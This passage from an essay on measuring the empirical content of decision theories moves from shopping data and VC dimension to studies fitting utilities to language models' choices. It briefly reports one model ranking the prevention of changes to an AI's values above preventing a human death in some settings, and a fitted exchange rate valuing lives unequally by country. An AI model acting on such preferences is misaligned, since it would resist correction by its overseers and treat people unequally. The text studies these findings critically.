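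For a machine, we may be able to read the program. Suppose a route planner adds up the minutes for each route and picks the route with the lowest total. Changing the minutes can change its choice, so it isn't an indifferent planner. It also stores travel times rather than a list of prescribed actions, which counts against the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. But we can't tell from the code whether the total is a cost that the program correctly minimises or a reward that it mistakenly minimises. We call it a cost because we assume that the programmer wanted to arrive sooner.

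## Measuring how much a representation rules out

Expected utility can't fit the cautious traveller, whereas committees of committees can fit any preferences among three cities, and unrestricted errors can fit almost any behaviour in a game. Most theories fall between these extremes, and it is seldom clear from the formula alone how much a theory rules out. Economists and computer scientists have several ways to measure this.

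### Two weeks of shopping

Suppose Dora spends £10 a week on coffee and cake.

| Week | Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | Coffees bought | Cakes bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 | 2 |

At the first week's prices, the second week's basket would have cost £8, so she could have bought it with £2 left for more of both. If she likes coffee and cake, she must therefore prefer the first basket. But at the second week's prices, the first basket would also have cost £8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both purchases.

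In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of a shopper's purchases fits some increasing utility function if and only if it contains no loop of this kind, meaning a chain of revealed preferences that leads from a basket back to itself with at least one strict step. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over another if the other cost no more at the time, and a strict preference if the other cost less. If such a function exists, so does one that assigns a basket halfway between two others at least their average utility. Economists can therefore add that assumption without ruling out any purchases that the rest of the theory allows.

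We can also measure how badly a shopper fails, by shrinking the budget in every comparison until the loop disappears. At 80% of Dora's budget, the other week's basket costs exactly the reduced amount, so neither preference is strict any longer and she scores 0.8 on Afriat's efficiency index.

Passing Afriat's test means little if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by simulating shoppers who divide their budgets at random. To fail on Dora's two budgets, a shopper must spend less than a third on coffee in the first week and less than a third on cake in the second. If every division is equally likely, 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of random shoppers fail and the other 8/9 pass. If prices had stayed the same and only her budget had grown, nobody could have failed. Household spending records can be a weak test because rising incomes may keep the budgets from crossing.

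Reinhard Selten suggested in 1991 that we score a theory by the share of actual observations it fits minus the share of possible observations it permits. If 95% of real shoppers passed on Dora's budgets, the theory would score 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06.

Of the 64 patterns of preference among three cities, a single utility function permits 13 and a single committee permits 29. If 60% of the people in a survey fitted a utility function and 75% fitted a committee, his score would be 0.40 for the utility function and 0.30 for the committee. Committees of committees would fit everyone and score zero. Limiting the number of members can restore some content. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya study theories that model a person as a fixed, finite number of selves, where a rule that meets certain conditions combines the selves' preferences. They show that these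 theories are fully falsifiable, meaning that they contain nothing beyond their empirical content.

Selten's score treats all 64 patterns as equally likely, although hardly anyone would expect them to be. Giving some patterns more weight could change the ranking of the theories.

### Questions that permit every answer

Another measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions to an agent on which a theory permits every pattern of answers. Under the theory that Dora strictly ranks three cities, we can ask whether she prefers Amsterdam or Bangkok, and whether she prefers Bangkok or Cardiff, and some ranking fits each of the four possible pairs of answers. If we also ask whether she prefers Amsterdam or Cardiff, there are eight patterns, and two of them are loops that no ranking fits. The theory's VC dimension is therefore 2.

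*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains the idea through Alice, a theorist, and Bob, a sceptical editor. Alice chooses the questions but can't tamper with her subjects' answers. Bob worries that she has chosen questions that no answers could make her theory fail. If she asks more questions than the theory's VC dimension, he knows that some combination of answers would have refuted it.

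If there are infinitely many options, Alice can use new ones in every question, so no loop can arise. The theory that preferences are complete and transitive then has infinite VC dimension, and Bob can never take reassurance from the number of questions alone.

Basu and Echenique apply the measure to theories of choice under uncertainty. They assume that the agent's utilities are known, so only its beliefs can vary. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether it will rain. Each question then amounts to asking whether the agent thinks rain is more likely than some figure. Nobody can think rain is both less than 30% likely and more than 60% likely, so two questions are enough to rule out some combination of answers. Basu and Echenique show that, for expected utility with n possible states of the world, n + 1 questions always rule out some combination. (They state the VC dimension as exactly n,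 but the rain example gives 1 for two states, so n is better read as an upper limit.) Dropping continuity, which allows lexicographic preferences, raises this limit by at most one.

Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, which gives each event a weight that need not behave like a probability, has a much higher VC dimension. Suppose there are ten states, and we ask whether the agent prefers a bet on five of them to half the prize for certain. There are 252 such bets. No set of five states contains another, so the theory lets us put each set's weight above or below one half independently, and every pattern of answers is possible. With 20 states and bets on ten of them, there are 184,756 such questions.

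Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule values each option at its lowest expected utility over a set C of probabilities. Its VC dimension is infinite when there are three or more states. To show this, we draw the possible probabilities for three states as points in a triangle, mark any number of points on a circle inside it, and draw a line separating each marked point from the others. For each marked point, we can design a choice between a fixed sum and a bet such that the agent takes the fixed sum exactly when C extends to that point's side of its line. We can then produce any pattern of choices by letting C be the polygon whose corners are the marked points where we want the agent to take the fixed sum.

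Basu and Echenique apply a theorem from machine learning which implies that an observer can learn to predict the agent reliably from enough choices if and only if the VC dimension is finite, and that the number of choices needed grows in proportion to it. They conclude that researchers who use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule need to restrict C, for example by limiting its number of corners. Counting a theory's parameters doesn't show whether an observer can learn to predict the agent, because some theories with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

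A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be refuted. A single choice of a bet that pays less in every state than the alternative would refute Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. VC dimension reflects only the questions most favourable to the theory, and an experimenter can ask others. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) proposes measures that it describes as more directly related to falsifiability.

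### Fitting invented data

Selten's score and VC dimension both count only exact fits. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose measuring how closely a theory can approximate data it doesn't fit exactly. In the published version, they illustrate the difference with two theories about a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second number to be larger than the first. The other divides the square of possible pairs into a fine grid and permits every other cell. Both permit half of all pairs, so Selten's method treats them as equally restrictive, but every pair is close to one that the grid theory permits. On a scale where 0 means a theory can fit anything, the first theory scores about 0.30 and the grid theory about 0.02.

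Their main example uses an experiment in which 179 people in Zurich valued 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. For instance, they valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs at 15.16 francs on average, although it pays 19 on average. Fudenberg and colleagues fit these answers with cumulative prospect theory, which for gains is Quiggin's rank-dependent rule with particular formulas for utility and for the weight of the better prize:

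u(z) = z^α and r(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The parameter α bends the utility function, γ controls how strongly the agent distorts probabilities, and η raises or lowers the weights overall.

A theory's completeness is its improvement in prediction over a simple baseline, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Here the baseline assumes that everyone values a lottery at its average payout. The baseline's average squared error was 98.3 and prospect theory's was 63.8. People gave different answers about the same lottery, so the lowest achievable error was about 61.9 rather than zero. Prospect theory is therefore (98.3 − 63.8)/(98.3 − 61.9), or about 95%, complete.

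To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 random sets of average answers. Each answer had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a clearly better lottery could not have a lower answer. They then fitted the theory to each set and divided the theory's error by the baseline's. A score of 1 would mean that the theory fits the random data no better than the baseline does.

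| Parameters free to vary | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and η | 95% | 0.29 |
| γ and η | 91% | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 84% | 0.43 |
| α only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

With all three parameters, prospect theory fits even random answers fairly well, so its good fit to real answers is less impressive than it looks. Fixing α so that utility is proportional to money lowers completeness by only four points and makes the theory much more restrictive. This version, with γ and η, is also more complete and more restrictive than the one with α and γ. Completeness and restrictiveness don't determine whether it is preferable to expected utility, which rules out more but predicts much less.

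These restrictiveness scores depend on which data we invent. When Fudenberg and colleagues made slightly high or slightly low answers a little more common, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Its score was 0.50 for lotteries with three prizes.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that economists who believe prospect theory also believe its parameters usually have certain values. She therefore draws the parameters at random from the range that earlier research makes plausible, instead of fitting them to the Zurich data. Prospect theory's completeness falls from 97% to 64%, and expected utility's only from 62% to 52%. The completeness of disappointment aversion, Faruk Gul's two-parameter theory, falls from 63% to 2%, so nearly all its success comes from fitting.

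Her 62% completeness for expected utility is far higher than the 18% in the table, mainly because she uses a worse baseline, the midpoint between a lottery's two prizes. With the average payout as the baseline, her errors give about 24%.

Einsiedler also separates what a theory's formula excludes from what its usual parameter values exclude. On her scale, prospect theory's formula alone has a restrictiveness of 0.14 and expected utility's 0.34. Adding the usual values raises these to 0.96 and 0.88, making prospect theory the more restrictive. This reversal depends on how she combines the two parts, and expected utility would remain more restrictive if the formula counted more than five times as much as the parameter values. Either way, most of what these theories exclude comes from the parameter values. The published estimates include some from the Zurich experiment itself, but these have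 little weight.

### Comparing theories of risky choice

Economists weighed fit against flexibility long before they had these measures. In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer reanalysed 23 datasets containing several thousand choices between lotteries. They listed the patterns of answers that each theory permits and treated all others as mistakes. In Allais's pair of choices, expected utility permits taking the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. If people of both kinds sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes are equally common in every choice, Allais's pattern and its reverse should occur equally often. A large surplus of Allais's pattern therefore counts against expected utility, even though mistakes could explain any single case.

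Harless and Camerer found that the best theory depended on how heavily they penalised flexibility. The theories that were best at some penalty were, from most to least flexible, mixed fanning (under which an agent grows more cautious as its prospects improve in some regions and less cautious in others), prospect theory, expected utility, and maximising the average payout. Expected utility fitted well when both lotteries in a pair had the same possible prizes, and poorly otherwise.

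In the same year John Hey and Chris Orme reported an experiment in which 80 people answered 100 questions about pairs of lotteries on two occasions. They fitted expected utility and several more general theories to each person separately, penalising extra parameters. For many people the more general theories were not clearly better, and Hey and Orme thought expected utility plus noise described behaviour reasonably well.

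In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used them to train neural networks. The most accurate networks let the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it was paired with, as Fishburn's two-place function does. Networks that had to give each gamble a single value, whatever it was paired with, predicted less well. But Fudenberg and colleagues note that testing models on new data tends to favour flexible ones as datasets grow, so a model's better predictions on such a test don't show how much it rules out.

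There is no convenient way to list the patterns a neural network permits. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, therefore test the whole procedure that produces a prediction. They invent a rule for valuing lotteries, give the procedure some examples of the rule, and measure how well the procedure predicts the rest. On real answers, a language model that predicted directly and an AI agent that wrote and ran its own code were almost equally complete, but the agent was much less restrictive. A two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as either and more restrictive than both.

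This measure can't distinguish a procedure that excludes many rules from one that learns them slowly. A badly designed program would also predict invented data poorly, and so count as restrictive. Reporting the score for different numbers of training examples helps, because a slow learner should keep improving as it gets more of them.

### Goals as short descriptions

We can also ask how long a description of an agent's choices has to be. Shah points out that listing arbitrary choices between each pair of N outcomes takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, while a ranking takes N. For 100 outcomes, that is 4,950 entries against 100. The saving is much greater with lotteries, since N utilities replace a list of infinitely many choices. Shah suggests thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a method of describing choices compactly.

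The saving disappears if outcomes are histories. With two actions and two observations at each of ten steps, a table of utilities needs 1,048,576 entries to represent a policy that specifies only 349,525 actions. A function that assigns 1 to histories that follow the policy is shorter, but writing it down requires describing the policy.

In the debate over Shah's argument, one commenter proposed requiring utility functions to be simple, and treating a system as having goals only if doing so shortens the description of its behaviour. Consider a robot that moves north, south, east or west on a grid of 100 squares. Listing the move it makes from each square takes 2 bits per square, or 200 bits. If it always takes the shortest route to one square, we can instead describe its behaviour by naming that square, which takes 7 bits, and adding a program for finding shortest routes. If the program takes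 120 bits, this description is 73 bits shorter than the list. On a grid of 16 squares, the list for such a robot takes only 32 bits, fewer than the program alone, so attributing a goal to the robot would make the description longer.

Limiting the length of a theory's hypotheses also limits what the theory can fit. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that a finite list of N hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, because permitting every pattern of answers to k yes-or-no questions takes at least 2ᵏ different hypotheses. If we allow only utility functions that we can describe in 20 bits or fewer, there are at most about two million of them, so for any 21 yes-or-no questions, at least one pattern of answers will refute them all.

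But the length of a description depends on the language. If the language already had an instruction for finding shortest routes, the goal would shorten the description even on the small grid. Any two general programming languages assign lengths that differ by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program can translate one into the other. For a small system, however, the translator may be longer than the rest of the description. We also can't tell from brevity whether the robot seeks its destination or is bad at avoiding it, as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner showed.

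In 2018 Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a problem of probability.

One way to judge whether a system is an agent is to compare how well two hypotheses predict its behaviour: that it is a device that maps inputs to outputs, or that it is an agent that plans towards a goal. The device hypothesis covers many possible mechanisms and the agent hypothesis covers many possible goals, with more weight on some than on others. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. This probability depends on the weights, much as the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

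In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how much a utility function helps us predict an agent's behaviour. They predict the agent's actions with a formula like the logit formula, using the value of λ that fits best, and compare these predictions with random guessing. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors, only one of which leads to its charger. If it always takes that door, assuming that its goal is to charge improves our predictions by 1 bit per choice. If it takes that door 75% of the time, the improvement is about 0.19 bits, and if it does so half the time, there is no improvement.

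If we don't know the goal, we can try every utility function that depends on certain features of the world and keep the highest score. That score depends on which features we allow. The twitching robot gets the highest possible score if utility may depend on its movements, because a function that rewards twitching predicts its behaviour perfectly. If utility may depend only on the lamp, which twitching doesn't affect, the robot scores zero.

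These measures also count a lack of ability as a lack of direction, since a robot that can't tell the doors apart scores the same as one that has no preference between them. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from direction in language models by testing each model on parts of a task and using the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole. They found that most models did worse than their abilities allowed. But their method measures how well a model pursues a goal the experimenters gave it, so a model working efficiently towards something else would also score badly.

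## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Developers train a language model to predict text, and then to give answers that people like. Neither step explicitly gives the model a utility function over states of the world, but we can ask it which of two states it would prefer and fit utilities to its answers. "Prefers" here means only that the model chooses one description more often than the other.

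Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they become more capable. Critics have mostly accepted that the utilities fit the models' choices, but have disputed what the fit shows.

### From answers to utilities

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, the researchers labelled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the two outcomes and asked again, because some models choose one letter more often regardless of the outcome. If a model chose the kayak nine times out of ten as option A and seven times out of ten as option B, they recorded an 80% preference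 for the kayak.

The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about every one. The researchers first asked about a random selection and fitted utilities to the answers. They then asked about more pairs, choosing outcomes that had seldom come up and whose utilities seemed close.

To fit the utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

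P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is a Thurstonian model, a relative of the logit formula in which some outcomes can have larger errors than others. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

When a model's answers to both orders of the options are pooled, always picking the first option counts as indifference rather than inconsistency. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that "always A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In support, they found that pooling the answers made the fitted utilities better at predicting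 held-out choices.

But GPT-4o might instead have been unable to compare $3,000 with the car, and the prompt doesn't allow that answer. As with Frida's trips, a small improvement would help to tell the two apart. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would not be indifferent in the ordinary sense.

### What the tests could have found

Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, as a proxy for completeness. More capable models were more decisive and more consistent when the order of the options was swapped. This result wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't test completeness. A decisive model might choose the same way each time between options it can't compare, and a hesitant model might be exactly indifferent, which completeness allows.

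The test of transitivity is better. The researchers sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the model's preferences formed a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices between each pair would produce loops in a quarter of the groups on average. The rate fell as models improved, and was below 1% for the largest.

They also checked whether the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. If the choices had no order, the utilities would predict about 50% of them.

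The noise term can't produce such a result by itself. Under the Thurstonian formula, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, so majority choices can't form a loop. For 500 outcomes, the formula has about 1,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the number of pairs. So the result shows that these models' choices largely follow a ranking, which wasn't guaranteed.

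A ranking need not reflect values. A program that always chose the description that came first alphabetically would be decisive and transitive, so a utility function would fit its choices exactly. Mazeika and colleagues can rule out this explanation for GPT-4o's choices, because the model's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4o predicts which outcome people would call better, since those answers would also be orderly in every language.

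### Lotteries

To test the expected-utility property, the researchers added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. They did the same for events with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic winner. The average error was smaller for more capable models in both tests. For unstated probabilities, the correlation between the error and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

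This test was demanding in one respect, because even an agent that satisfied all four axioms could fail it if its errors were not of the assumed kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures utilities with lotteries, whereas this test takes its scale from how often a model's choices vary, and the two scales need not agree.

But a small average error doesn't show that a model satisfies independence. Buchak's agent makes Allais's choices, which violate independence. Yet the values we calculated for Allais's four options differ from their expected utilities by only about 0.09 on average, less than a twentieth of the distance between the best and worst outcomes.

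Random answers make it difficult to test directly for Allais's pattern. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), which isn't about language models, points out that the usual comparison of two choices is biased against expected utility when choices are noisy. Suppose a model chooses a safe lottery over a risky one 80% of the time. If we divide the chances of winning in both lotteries by four, the difference in expected utility also falls to a quarter of its size, and under the logit formula the model chooses the safer lottery only 59% of the time. It will switch from safe to risky in 33% of paired trials and from risky to safe in 12%. This looks like Allais's pattern, although the utilities never change. A convincing test on language models would have to estimate the noise as well.

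Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a portfolio task and found that all of them were averse to risk, to different degrees, which is compatible with expected utility. The models also rejected options that were strictly worse than others. But their preferences changed between versions of the prompt, and they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a third option not affect the relative chances of choosing the other two. Choices that follow the logit formula satisfy this condition, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimate models' beliefs along with their utilities, and accept that models can observably fail to maximise expected utility.

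### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. To test this, they took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had the model choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, and checked whether it chose each version at least as often as the next less desirable one.

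Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of comparisons passed at every step. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
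| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than Mini, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Letting a model reason before answering helped in most cases, but not for GLM-4.5.

The test is so strict that a model fails if it chooses one version 95% of the time and the next 90% of the time, even though it prefers both to the alternative. Most failures must have been fairly small, because curves that never fall fitted the results closely. The failures are therefore compatible with a very low rate of loops.

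The noise term in the Thurstonian formula can hide cases where a language model chooses an outcome less often after it is improved. Suppose an outcome has a mean utility of 1 and no variance, and the alternative has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model chooses the outcome 84% of the time. If an improved version of the outcome has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1, the model chooses it over the same alternative only 80% of the time. Under the formula, the improved version is better but its value is less certain, while Ajayi and colleagues treat the drop as incoherence.

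### The same question in another setting

When Mazeika and colleagues varied the question's punctuation, wording and option labels, and inserted unrelated software logs before it, the utilities hardly changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues instead made the choice part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They fitted utilities for 50 outcomes to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four such settings and a neutral one.

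The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But the high correlation partly reflects easy comparisons, such as saving a life against owing money. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the neutral setting.

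Changes of this kind matter most for Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They didn't get this figure by asking GPT-4o about that trade. They fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and calculated which numbers had equal utility. Because of the logarithm, small differences in utility become large differences in lives. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 in b makes ten lives in one country equal to one in the other, while a difference of 0.8 makes it five.

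Trhlik and colleagues use a simpler exchange rate, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities when "no change" has utility zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this is sampling noise, since the highest of five estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true rate were the same in all five settings. Still, quoting one exchange rate as a fixed property of a model would be unwise.

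### Choosing a task and doing it

In the studies described so far, the models did not have to act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, start on whatever they chose. The models chose between two questions to answer or between two work tasks, with the tasks drawn from 44 occupations. In another experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They were more likely to choose the shorter version when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

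When the models chose between questions, loops were less common among the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67. But Wang and colleagues did not pool the two orders of presenting each pair for this measure. A model that always answers "A" when the order is random produces loops in a quarter of all groups of three, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would call it indifferent. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter could easily be chance. So part of the apparent growth in coherence is that more capable models are less likely to choose an option because of its position.

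Nearly all the models preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they write when they can write anything, which suggests that their choices agree with their behaviour in a different situation. However, these were the only questions in that experiment that a language model had written, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether models work harder for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. They asked their seven models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry could fund.

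The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were able to write better. When they were told how important it was to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the combinations. The outcome at stake could also affect the quality of the entries, since those written for a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

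A model might care about the outcomes but not believe in the sponsor, or it might already be writing as well as it thinks it can without further instructions. The reaction to harmful causes doesn't settle this, because developers train models to avoid helping with them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

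Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that models use their utilities. The researchers could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But a model can contain information without using it, and naming a painting is another way of stating a preference. We can therefore infer from a good fit which descriptions these models tend to choose in the settings tested, but not that they will try to bring about the outcomes described.
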